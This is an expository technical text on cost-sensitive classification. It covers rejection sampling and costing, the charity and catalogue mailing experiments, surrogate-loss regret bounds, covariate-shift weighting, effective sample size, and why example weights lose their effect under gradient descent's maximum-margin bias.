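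Programs that don't accept weights need a training set that already reflects the costs. One way to make it is sampling with replacement, which draws repeatedly from the original examples with probability proportional to cost. In 100,000 draws from the charity data, a non-donor appears 0.5 times on average, an average donor 11 times and a $200 donor 149 times. The proportions are right, but 100,000 independent draws from D̂ would look different, because independent draws from a large population would rarely include the same person twice.

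Zadrozny and colleagues proposed cost-proportionate rejection sampling, which creates no duplicates:

1. Choose a number Z at least as large as the largest cost.
2. Go through the training set once, keeping each example with probability c/Z.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, without weights, on the examples that remain.

An example occurs and survives with probability D(x, y, c) · c/Z. Dividing by the overall survival rate, N/Z, gives (c/N) · D(x, y, c), which is D̂. If the original examples are independent, the survivors are too, so any guarantee about an ordinary learning program's error rate also bounds its expected cost. If the program, trained on that many examples from D̂, has an error rate of at most ε on new examples from D̂, its expected cost under D is at most Nε.

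Rejection sampling, however, discards most of the data. With Z set to $199.32, the cost of missing a $200 donor, it keeps only 0.7% of the charity's training set, or about 670 people, roughly 360 of them donors. Zadrozny and colleagues therefore drew many such samples, trained a classifier on each and averaged the predictions, a method they named "costing". Over 200 samples, an average donor appears about 15 times, but never twice in the same sample. Each classifier is quick to train because its sample is small.

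A single extreme cost can shrink every sample, since it sets Z. *Cost-Proportionate Sampling*, the guide to the current software package Empulse, describes a default that caps costs at the 97.5th percentile. Only 5.1% of the people in the charity data donated, so this default would give roughly the larger half of the gifts the same cost. The samples would be bigger, but the classifier would minimise the capped costs instead of the real ones.

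### Profits from the charity and catalogue mailings

The competition's organisers judged entries by their profit on a separate group of 96,367 people. Writing to all of them would have earned $10,560, and the winning entry earned $14,712, according to the results in KDnuggets (1998), a data-mining newsletter. Zadrozny and colleagues used the same test group:

| Program | Method | Test profit |
|---|---|---|
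| Boosted naive Bayes | No weights | −$1.36 |
| Boosted naive Bayes | Weights | $14,489 |
| C4.5 decision tree | Weights | $118 |
| C4.5 decision tree | 100,000 draws with replacement | $2,259 |
| C4.5 decision tree | Costing, 200 samples | $15,016 |

The loss of $1.36 equals the postage on two unanswered letters. Without weights, boosted naive Bayes predicted that almost nobody would donate. Weighting the examples would have put it third in the competition.

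Costing with C4.5 beat the winning entry by $304, which is weak evidence that it was the better method. The contestants submitted their entries without seeing the test results, which were public by 2003. A few large gifts also have a big effect on the totals. The winner's profit per letter had a standard deviation of $5.57, which implies a standard error of about $1,300 on the total from its 56,330 letters. The difference between two good mailing lists varies less than that because they share many names, but one $500 donor in the test group could still reverse the order. The gap between $118 and $15,016 is far too large to be explained by such chance variation.

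The second dataset, DMEF-2, came from the Direct Marketing Educational Foundation and covered 96,551 customers of a catalogue company. About 2.5% of them had bought from the catalogue being studied. The data didn't include the cost of sending a catalogue, so Zadrozny and colleagues assumed $2. They trained on half the customers and tested on the other half, where sending everyone a catalogue would have earned $27,584. Weights again worked well for boosted naive Bayes, which made $36,381, and badly for C4.5, which made $478. Costing with 200 samples raised C4.5's profit to $37,500.

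### Overfitting through duplicated examples

The tree that C4.5 grew from 100,000 draws with replacement made $40,704 on the charity's training data, nearly four times what writing to everyone would have earned, but only $2,259 on the test group.

C4.5 normally guards against overfitting by pruning, and duplicates defeat that guard. To decide whether a branch is worth keeping, C4.5 makes a pessimistic estimate of the error rate in each leaf. For a leaf with n training examples and no errors, the estimate at the default setting is

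1 − 0.25^(1/n).

C4.5 estimates a 75% error rate for a leaf containing one donor, so it is likely to prune the leaf. If the sample includes 11 copies of that donor, the estimate falls to 12%, and with 149 copies it falls below 1%. The formula treats the copies as separate donors, although the evidence still comes from one person. The tree can therefore keep branches that pick out individual donors by accidental combinations of age, neighbourhood and past gifts, which are of little use for predicting whether other people will donate.

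Drummond and Holte found support for this explanation when they made C4.5's safeguards stricter in proportion to the number of copies. With 2.5 times as many examples of one class, for instance, they raised the minimum leaf size from 2 to 5 and lowered the pruning confidence from 25% to 10%. On the sonar data, where copying had previously made almost no difference, the trees then responded to costs about as well as trees grown after deleting examples. This adjustment would be harder to apply to the charity data, because the number of copies per person ranges from none to about 149 and no single setting suits them all.

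Drummond and Holte had also found that weighting an example affects C4.5 much as copying it does, which probably explains the $118. C4.5 counts an example with a weight of 11 as 11 examples.

This was an early case of overfitting undermining cost weights, but the mechanism differs from the one Byrd and Lipton later studied in neural networks. In C4.5, the weights made overfitting worse by making one person look like many, whereas in a network that memorises its data, the weights can lose their influence. Removing duplicates helps C4.5 but doesn't stop a network from memorising the remaining examples.

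Costing removed duplicates, but it also averaged 200 trees, which usually helps an unstable program such as C4.5, so the rise from $2,259 to $15,016 reflects both changes. In *Roulette sampling for cost-sensitive learning*, Sheng and Ling (2007) tested a method that draws examples in proportion to cost, isn't limited to small samples, and averages the resulting classifiers. It beat costing on most of their datasets, and they concluded that averaging more classifiers can't make up for the small size of rejection samples. Duplicates may therefore do less harm when a method averages many classifiers than they did in the single tree of 2003.

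For some training methods, resampling is safer than weighting. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each example or small batch. In one of their examples, a group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the training data, so its examples get a weight of 6. The best value of the model's single parameter is 1. At the chosen step size, an unweighted example from this group moves the parameter halfway towards 1. A weight of 6 makes the step six times as long, so the parameter lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away as it started. After a few such steps it can get stuck near a worse solution. Resampling draws the group 60% of the time and keeps the steps at their normal length, so the parameter stays close to 1. The average step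 is the same with either method, but individual steps vary much more with weighting.

### A later test with less tangible costs

The mailing experiments had costs in dollars and a rare class that ordinary training ignored. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tried weights and costing on data that generally had neither. For 1.8 million online comments, they based the cost of misclassifying each comment on how far annotators agreed about whether it was toxic. With y votes for "toxic" and n against, the cost is the absolute value of log((y + 1)/(n + 1)), so misclassifying a comment with a 10–0 vote costs about seven times as much as misclassifying one with a 6–4 vote. For blood-pressure data, the cost was the distance from the threshold for hypertension. They also built an artificial dataset whose costs were almost entirely predictable from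 the inputs.

They measured the cost of a classifier's errors as a percentage of the total cost of getting every example wrong:

| | Ordinary training | Weights | Costing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | 14.48% |
| Artificial data | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.78% |

None of the cost-based methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. On the comments, the ordinary classifier got 5.3% of examples wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had also divided the annotators. It already did well on the high-cost comments, which were the clear ones. In the charity mailing, ordinary training misclassified nearly all the high-cost examples, which left much more for weights to correct.

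Kang and Mussmann suggest that weights help when a model can predict the costs from the inputs. Weights improved the results on the artificial data, which fits this idea. But costing made the results worse on the same data, and that is easier to explain by the examples that rejection sampling throws away.

### Extension to several classes

The translation theorem needs one cost per example, but with several classes each wrong label can have its own cost. Abe, Zadrozny and Langford (2004) dealt with this in *An Iterative Method for Multi-class Cost-sensitive Learning* by turning each example into a set of weighted yes-or-no questions, one for each possible label.

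The method builds an ensemble of classifiers, starting with one that picks labels at random. In each round, it calculates the ensemble's expected cost on an example and subtracts each label's cost in turn. The correct answer to a label's question is "yes" if the difference is positive, meaning that the label would be an improvement, and "no" if it is negative. The size of the difference becomes the question's weight. The method then trains an ordinary two-class classifier on the weighted questions and adds it to the ensemble.

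Suppose an example belongs to class 1, and that labelling it class 2 costs 10 while labelling it class 3 costs 2. Random guessing has an expected cost of (0 + 10 + 2)/3 = 4. By a later round, the ensemble might have reduced this to 1:

| Label | Cost | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | yes, weight 4 | yes, weight 1 |
| Class 2 | 10 | no, weight 6 | no, weight 9 |
| Class 3 | 2 | yes, weight 2 | no, weight 1 |

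At first, class 3 counts as an acceptable answer because it is better than guessing, but it stops counting as one once the ensemble has improved. The older shortcut of adding up the costs would give this example a single weight of 12.

Abe and colleagues proved that, for one version of the method, the cost on the training data keeps falling as long as each new classifier does somewhat better than chance on its weighted questions. In their experiments, the method generally produced lower costs than existing methods, including MetaCost. The proof covers only training cost, so low costs on new data depend on the classifiers generalising.

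*Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* (2017) describes other methods of dividing up the problem, which turn the costs into weights for a set of two-class problems. Some train a classifier for each pair of classes and let the classifiers vote, as Zhou and Liu did. Another, the filter tree, compares classes in a knockout tournament, where the winner of each comparison goes on to the next.

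## When weights change what a model learns

The translation theorem concerns the number of errors, but most training programs minimise a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. The earlier formula for a model's best output under weighted cross-entropy extends to any pair of weights, w₁ for pneumonia cases and w₀ for healthy ones, because only their ratio matters. Let q now stand for the true probability of pneumonia and p for the model's output. Putting w₁/w₀ in place of the cost c gives

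p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

The loss curves upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so there is no other minimum. Weights of 99 and 1 give these outputs:

| True probability q | Best output p |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.332 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 |

The output p rises with q, so the patients stay in the same order, and, as before, a cut at 0.5 on p matches a cut at 0.01 on q. The odds p/(1 − p) are 99 times q/(1 − q) for every patient. Many classifiers first calculate a score, the logarithm of the odds, and then convert it to a probability. The weights add log 99, or about 4.6, to every such score.

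Autor and colleagues prove that the formula holds for every strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the output equals the true probability. Squared error is another example.

### From a low loss to low costs

A trained model only approximately minimises its surrogate loss. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, Scott (2010) examines whether this is enough, using regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest that any function could achieve. A surrogate loss leads to cost-optimal decisions if near-zero surrogate regret guarantees near-zero regret in the cost.

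Scott's condition for this applies to each value of q separately. Unless q is exactly at the threshold, every output on the wrong side of the cut must have a higher expected loss than the best output. For a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia, the best output is 0.84, with an expected weighted loss of 2.60, while any output of 0.5 or less has an expected loss of at least 4.09. Sending this patient home adds 4 to the expected cost and at least 1.49 to the surrogate loss.

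Scott proves that if a loss meets the condition for equal costs, multiplying each class's part of the loss by that class's cost makes it meet the condition for the corresponding threshold. Convex losses have a simple check at a score of zero, where p is 0.5. At that point, a pneumonia case pulls the score up with a slope of 99/2 = 49.5, and a healthy case pulls it down with a slope of 0.5. The two pulls cancel among patients with a 1% risk, because 0.01 × 49.5 = 0.99 × 0.5. Weights that engineers choose to improve results on unbalanced data usually fail this check, because the pulls cancel at some other risk.

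When the condition holds, Scott's theorem also limits how large the cost regret can be. For cross-entropy with weights of 99 and 1, it gives

excess cost ≤ √(198 × excess loss).

An excess loss of 0.02 per patient therefore allows an excess cost of about 2. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, raising the alarm for everyone costs only 0.99 per patient, so the bound improves on that policy only when the excess loss is below 0.005. The bound shows that the costs eventually approach their minimum, but it guarantees little about a model trained on a modest sample.

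*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) extended the theory to problems such as the charity mailing. The best output of a weighted cross-entropy model for the mailing is A/(A + B), where A is the expected cost of leaving the person out and B is the expected cost of wasted postage. Suppose 5% of a group would give $20 each and the rest nothing. With postage of $0.68, A is 0.05 × 19.32 = 0.97 and B is 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.65. The output is 0.60, which is above 0.5, so the charity should write. The average gift of $1 also exceeds the postage, so comparing the two directly gives the same answer.

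The strength of the guarantee depends on the loss function and the size of the gifts. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the excess cost is never larger than the excess surrogate loss. With cross-entropy, when the excess loss is small, the bound grows with its square root if gifts have a fixed upper limit. If only the variance of the gifts is limited, the bound grows with the cube root, which is a weaker guarantee. Rare, very large gifts therefore make it harder to infer low costs from a low surrogate loss.

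In *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs* (2018), Hepburn, McConville and colleagues trained neural networks on credit risk and music genre classification, with a separate cost matrix for each example. With a suitable loss, total costs were lower than with conventional cost-sensitive methods. Their method used the matrices during testing as well as training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

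When the costs are uncertain, averaging over their possible values can turn the expected cost into a smooth function that a program can minimise directly, without a surrogate loss. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives a family of losses this way, including cross-entropy and squared error.

All these regret bounds compare a model with the best of all possible functions, over the whole population. Scott notes that proving a particular training method reaches the lowest cost typically also requires a model family that can approximate any function and a training loss that stays close to the expected loss for every model in the family. Simple models fail the first requirement, and models that memorise their training data can fail the second.

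### Models too simple for the truth

A model family is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true probabilities. Such a model must be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrate this with an artificial population that has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and equal numbers of positives and negatives. Both measurements follow bell curves in each class. Positives average 0.5 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, and negatives the reverse. Positives also vary more on x₁, with a variance of 1 instead of 0.5, and negatives vary more on x₂. The true log-odds work out as

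½(x₁² + x₁ − x₂² − x₂).

A linear classifier can only draw a straight boundary, so it can't reproduce the squares, and the angle of the best boundary depends on the costs. When misses have a very high cost, the classifier should label only examples with a very high x₂ as negative, because those are almost certainly negative. When false alarms have a very high cost, it should label only examples with a very high x₁ as positive. These two boundaries are at right angles. Ordinary training produces a diagonal boundary, and changing the threshold shifts it without changing its angle.

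If the classifier also receives x₁² and x₂² as inputs, it can represent the true formula. Given enough data, unweighted training recovers that formula, and a new cost ratio requires only a new threshold. Training with weights of 99 and 1 recovers the same formula plus a constant, ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

In the misspecified case, the gain from weights depended on the amount of data. With ten training examples, none of the cost-sensitive methods reliably found the right direction for the line. With 10,000, moving the ordinary classifier's threshold brought its cost close to the lowest any line could achieve, because most of its additional errors had low costs.

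Dmochowski and colleagues found a larger difference with a linear classifier on the records of 1,000 borrowers from a German bank. They assigned each loan its own profit or loss. The average profit per applicant was 3.0 Deutsche Marks with ordinary training and an adjusted threshold, and 19.8 with weighted training. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The difference was significant in a sign test, but that test is based only on how often one method beats the other, not by how much.

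Weights don't guarantee the lowest-cost classifier in a misspecified family either. Weighted training minimises the weighted cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on a smoothed version of the cost. Minimising the smoothed cost itself earned 21.2 Marks per applicant, not significantly different from the weighted result. The smoothed cost is also harder to minimise because it can have many local minima.

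### Shifts in the inputs

Unlike class weights, weights that correct for a change in the mix of inputs depend only on x, so they multiply both parts of the loss by the same number. This makes w₁ equal to w₀, so they cancel in the formula for p, leaving p = q. The target for each patient stays the same, and the weights change only how much each kind of patient counts in the overall fit.

Suppose 2% of young patients and 10% of old patients have a disease. A hospital trains a model on data in which 90% of patients are young, then uses it in a clinic where 90% are old. If the model must give every patient the same probability, training without weights sets that probability at 2.8%, the average in the training data. Weights of 1/9 for young patients and 9 for old patients raise it to 9.2%, the average in the clinic. But a model with a separate probability for each age group learns 2% and 10%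 with or without weights.

Shimodaira (2000) proved general versions of both results in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Equal weights are best when the model family contains the true model, but when the family is misspecified, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio described earlier, p_te(x)/p_tr(x). For moderate samples, the best weighting lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

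Shimodaira compared only ways of weighting the same likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, when the model family contains the truth, no method of any kind improves on the worst-case error of ordinary training by more than a constant factor. The error still depends on the shift. For example, if a model has to learn a single slope through the origin, and inputs in the target population are typically three times as large as in the training data, it needs about nine times as many examples for the same accuracy, because weights can't supply the missing information. For misspecified families, they showed that density-ratio weights are optimal in certain worst cases, provided the ratio has an upper limit.

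Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any distribution. But the proof requires a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, and its main version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. A network that can fit all its training labels in many different ways meets neither condition.

Error costs still matter despite this result. Class weights multiply the two parts of the loss by different numbers, which changes the target from q to p. A hospital whose model gives perfect values of q still needs a threshold of 1%. The hospital has to include the costs in either the weights or the threshold, and it can choose between them if the model is well specified and there is enough data.

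### The price in variance

Weights make a fitted model noisier, because it relies more heavily on some examples than on others. If the losses on n examples are independent and have the same variance σ², their ordinary average has a variance of σ²/n. Their weighted average has a variance of σ²Σw²/(Σw)². The number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance is the effective sample size:

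(Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose a training set has ten pneumonia X-rays with a weight of 99 each and 990 healthy ones with a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 1,980 and their squares add up to 99,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,980²/99,000 = 39.6, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones.

The ten pneumonia X-rays limit the effective sample size because they carry half the total weight. If the hospital collected more healthy X-rays and adjusted the weights so that each class still carried half the total, the effective sample size would never exceed 40. Ten more pneumonia X-rays, with the same adjustment, would raise it to about 78.

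Elvira, Martino and Robert (2022), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe the formula as a rule-of-thumb approximation. The approximation is especially rough for cost weights, because losses on sick and healthy patients rarely have the same variance.

For shifts in the inputs, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect the effective sample size to a bound on how far the expected loss can exceed the weighted training loss. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size as a share of the actual sample size, so a share of 4% makes the bound five times as large as it would be with equal weights. They also prove that adding features cannot increase this share in the population. Adding features often reduces it, because they make the training and target populations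 easier to tell apart. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of features before weighting.

Whether input weights are worth the noise they add depends on the model. If the model family contains the truth, the weights correct nothing, and Ge and colleagues prove that ordinary training then needs fewer examples. For a simple, misspecified model, the noise may be small enough to accept. Dmochowski and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 15 features on 41,438 examples of brain activity, only 830 of them positive. Weights that balance the classes reduce the effective sample size to about 3,250, which is still ample for so few parameters, and weighted training performed close to the best of the methods they tried. They warn that a complex model could overfit the few examples that are costly to misclassify, even when the whole dataset is large.

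### One example per region

Class weights change a fitted probability only where the model has to give the same probability to examples with different labels. This is easiest to see in a model that divides patients into regions and fits one probability to each, as a decision tree does. The table shows the fit for a region that contains one sick patient:

| Patients in the region | Fit without weights | Fit with weights of 99 and 1 |
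|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the region with ten patients, the weights change all ten predictions from "healthy" to "sick". Nine of these are false alarms, but that is better than missing the one sick patient when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If every patient has a separate region, however, the fitted value is 1 for each sick patient and 0 for each healthy one, whatever the weights. A memorising network approaches this limit during training.

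*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) cites Shimodaira's result as an early warning that weights may have no effect on models that fit all their data. But the practical consequences are very different for a well-specified model and one that memorises its training data. Suppose a new patient has a 5% chance of pneumonia. A well-specified model with enough data gives a probability close to 5%, so the hospital can still apply its costs through the threshold. If a memorising model has fitted the region around the patient to a single healthy person, it gives a probability of 0, and no threshold above zero will flag the patient.

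## Why weights fade when a model fits every training example

A model with zero loss on every training example also has zero weighted loss, whatever the weights. Weights and losses are never negative, so no other model can do better on those examples. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, proved a more general result by treating reweighting as a game. The learner chooses a model, and an adversary then weights the inputs to maximise the model's average loss. If one model has the lowest expected loss at every input, it is the best choice against any adversary. With unlimited data and some technical conditions, training without weights finds a model that is just as good.

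Wen and colleagues used the game to test whether a model needs weights. They trained one model normally and another against the adversary, then compared the highest loss the adversary could inflict on each. With linear models, these losses differed significantly on two of ten datasets, one about liver disorders and one about cars. Neither difference was significant with more flexible models, so the extra flexibility had largely removed the need for weights.

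The adversary in this game can only weight inputs, as when a hospital's mix of patients changes. Class weights that reflect unequal misclassification costs have no effect only when the model fits every training label exactly.

Even when a model fits every training example, its cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, and the weights could still influence which of the many perfect fits training finds. We have to follow the model through training to see what effect the weights have.

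### The maximum-margin theorem

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out which linear classifier training leads to. A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. If the label y is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, the margin of an example is y(w·x), which is above zero when the prediction is right. Doubling w doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so margins should be compared between vectors of the same length. Among vectors of a given length, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest margin is largest. Up to scaling, it is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, written ŵ.

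Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeated small steps, each computed from all the examples. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, after t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches the direction of ŵ. This holds for cross-entropy and for any other smooth, decreasing loss whose slope dies away exponentially. The starting point makes no difference to the limit, and neither does the step size, provided it is small enough.

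The proof begins with the fact that no finite w minimises the loss. If w separates the data, 2w does too, with larger margins and a lower loss, so gradient descent keeps making w longer. For large margins, the slope of cross-entropy is close to e^(−margin), so each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows.

Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 1.5 when w has length 1. At length 10, their margins are 10 and 15, and the nearer example pulls e⁵ ≈ 148 times as hard as the farther one. At length 20, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard. A weight of 99 on the farther example makes up the difference only until w reaches a length of about 9.2. Eventually almost all the pull comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors. The direction of w then becomes a combination of the support vectors with no negative coefficients, and this property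 identifies ŵ.

The direction of the model's parameter vector approaches that of ŵ very slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the two directions falls only in proportion to 1/log t.

The theorem assumes a score with no constant term. Adding one as the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1 can change the limit, because the constant then counts towards the length of w. For example, with a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −5, gradient descent converges to a boundary at x = −1, while the usual maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the examples, at x = −2. Neither boundary depends on how many times each example appears.

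### Copying and deleting examples

Byrd and Lipton noted that the theorem implies that reweighting the examples cannot change the maximum-margin classifier, because that classifier depends only on where the examples lie.

Wang and colleagues' argument covers whole-number weights, which affect the training loss in the same way as extra copies of an example. Each copy has the same margin as the original example, so adding copies doesn't change any classifier's smallest margin. The enlarged dataset therefore has the same maximum-margin classifier as the original dataset, and by the theorem, gradient descent approaches that classifier. The argument extends to fractional weights by rescaling them to whole numbers. For example, weights of 1.5 and 1 produce the same steps as weights of 3 and 2 with half the step size.

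Deleting examples, unlike reweighting them, can change the boundary that training approaches. With a positive example at x = 1 and negatives at −1 and −3, the boundary approaches 0 whatever their weights. If the negative at −1 is deleted, the boundary approaches −1 instead. Under Elkan's theorem, deleting healthy X-rays and reducing their weight are interchangeable, which is correct for true probabilities. On separable data the two can lead to different classifiers, because deletion can remove a support vector, while a small positive weight keeps it in the training set.

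### Two examples with unequal weights

The theorem describes a limit, and an example with an exact solution shows how far from it training can remain. Place a pneumonia patient at x = 1 with a weight of 99 and a healthy patient at x = −1 with a weight of 1. The classifier's score is f(x) = ax + b, starting from a = b = 0. Exponential loss, e raised to minus the margin, has the same tail as cross-entropy and makes the equations solvable. The total loss is

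99e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b)).

Write u = a + b for the margin of the pneumonia patient and v = a − b for the margin of the healthy one. Gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes a at the rate 99e^(−u) + e^(−v) and b at the rate 99e^(−u) − e^(−v). Adding and subtracting these rates gives a separate equation for each margin:

du/dt = 198e^(−u) and dv/dt = 2e^(−v).

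The solutions are u = ln(1 + 198t) and v = ln(1 + 2t). The boundary is the point where the score is zero, x = −b/a = −(u − v)/(u + v).

| Time t | Margin, pneumonia | Margin, healthy | Boundary | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 | 1.10 | −0.66 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 9.89 | 5.30 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| 10⁶ | 19.10 | 14.51 | −0.14 | 0.000001 |

Without weights, both margins would be ln(1 + 2t) and the boundary would stay at 0, its maximum-margin position, throughout training. The weights first shift the boundary towards the healthy patient, so the model classifies more of the line as pneumonia, but the boundary then gradually moves back towards 0.

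The gap between the margins tends to ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and b, which is half the gap, tends to 2.3. A weight of 99 adds the same 2.3 to the best score under exponential loss in a well-specified model with enough data. The weights therefore keep their full effect on b, but they lose their effect on decisions because a grows without limit, so a fixed shift of 2.3 matters less and less.

The decline is logarithmic. The boundary moves back to −0.1 at t ≈ 5 × 10⁸ and to −0.05 at t ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸. Since t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size, no real training run would get that far. At t = 10⁶ the loss is down to one millionth, but the weights still move the boundary by 14% of the distance to the healthy patient.

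Larger weights cannot make up for the decline either. Squaring the weight, from 99 to 9,801, only doubles the eventual gap between the margins, so when t = 10⁶ the boundary is at −0.24 instead of −0.14. Cross-entropy gives similar results to exponential loss, with the boundary at −0.74 when t = 1 and −0.30 when t = 100.

The growth in a also affects a decision threshold. After unweighted training with cross-entropy, a threshold of 1% puts the cut where the score is −4.6. In this example, the cut is at x = −0.87 when t = 100 and at x = −0.32 when t = 10⁶. It is further from 0 than the weighted model's boundary, but it also moves toward 0 as t grows.

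### Proofs for linear models and networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, weighted gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin direction as ordinary training, at the same 1/log t rate, where t is the number of training steps. The proof covers any weights that lie between 1/M and M for some fixed number M, so none can be zero.

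The weights can still affect how quickly training reaches the final boundary. Xu and colleagues derive a bound for a limited number of steps, and one of its terms uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the mismatch between the weights and the support vectors' contributions to ŵ. The divergence is zero when the two sets of proportions agree and grows as they move apart. In the two-patient example both patients contribute equally, so equal weights give a divergence of 0 and weights of 99 and 1 give 1.61. The exact solution is consistent with this, since equal weights put the boundary in its final position immediately.

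On this basis, Xu and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to examples near the boundary, which are hard to classify. This may help training reach a large margin sooner, but it does little for a hospital with unequal error costs, because the classifier it reaches still ignores those costs.

Their result for networks needs more assumptions:

- The network must classify every training example correctly at some point during training.
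- Its output must change smoothly as its parameters change.
- Multiplying all its parameters by a number c must multiply its output by a fixed power of c.

The last condition excludes bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that networks using ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, don't satisfy the smoothness condition.

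Another approach is to add a penalty on the length of the parameter vector and study the parameters that minimise the penalised loss, instead of following gradient descent step by step. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the network's smallest margin, measured at a fixed parameter length, approaches the largest value the network can achieve, whatever the example weights are.

This conclusion is weaker than the linear one because a linear problem has a single maximum-margin direction, while several networks can share the same largest margin and classify new examples differently. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, examines this for networks with one hidden layer that choose between two treatments. Each patient's weight is the outcome of the treatment they received, divided by the probability of receiving it. Positive weights leave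 the maximum-margin problem unchanged, but Wang notes that they may affect the path of training and which solution to that problem the network reaches. Nobody has shown that weights have no lasting effect on the predictions of networks in general.

Xu and colleagues also ask how weights affect errors on a target population with a different mix of inputs. Their upper bound on the error rate has two main parts. One is the share of training examples whose margin falls below a chosen level γ, with each example counted according to its density ratio. The other is proportional to

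√(χ² + 1) / (γ√n),

where n is the number of training examples and χ² measures the difference between the two populations. Take the hospital that trains on 90% young patients and then uses its model in a clinic where 90% are old. There χ² + 1 is 8.1, the inverse of the effective sample size as a share of the actual one. The shift therefore makes the second part of the bound 2.8 times as large, and no choice of training weights can reduce that factor.

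The weights affect the bound only through the margins. After a limited number of training steps, well-chosen weights may have produced larger margins, especially on the kinds of patient that are common in the clinic. So there is reason to expect some benefit from weights in practice, though reducing an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

### Weights that change during training

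If fixed weights lose their effect, a natural response is to keep raising the weights of the groups of examples the model handles worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by multiplying each group's weight after every training step by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the class of methods in which each step lowers a weighted average of the losses, however the weights are set. The class includes Group DRO, fixed weights and ordinary training, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

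Zhai and colleagues' argument is simplest for a linear model trained with squared error. Each training step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. With 1,000 X-rays and a million parameters, training can therefore reach only a 1,000-dimensional part of the parameter space. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one point in that part fits all 1,000 labels. The example weights change the steps taken, but training must end at this point if it brings the loss to zero. They checked the result with a 784-parameter model and six images of handwritten digits, five of them zeros. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

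They extended this to very wide networks, whose parameters move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' outputs on any new input shrinks to zero as the width increases. But networks of practical size can change much more during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such results may not apply to those networks.

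Training a linear model with cross-entropy and example weights that change during training leads to the maximum-margin classifier if the weights do not approach zero, the training loss approaches zero, and the direction of the parameters converges. Zhai and colleagues prove that the last two conditions hold if the weights converge to positive values and the gradient steps are small enough.

The two-patient example shows why the condition on the weights is needed. Suppose the healthy patient's weight falls over time as 1/(1 + t), while the pneumonia patient's stays at 99. The healthy patient's margin is then ln(1 + 2 ln(1 + t)), which still grows without limit, but far more slowly. The boundary is at −0.70 when t = 10⁶ and approaches −1, the healthy patient's position, as t grows. Unlike any fixed positive weight, a weight that shrinks to zero can therefore change the limit.

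The argument for wide networks does not hold for cross-entropy, because the parameters grow without limit and the network stops behaving like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues therefore penalise large parameters. If the training loss still falls below ε, the network makes the same prediction as an unweighted maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's score exceeds a constant times 1/√(−log 2ε). The value of 1/√(−log 2ε) is 0.34 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.24 for ε = 10⁻⁸, so cutting the loss 10,000-fold narrows the range of scores in which the weights might still matter by less than a third.

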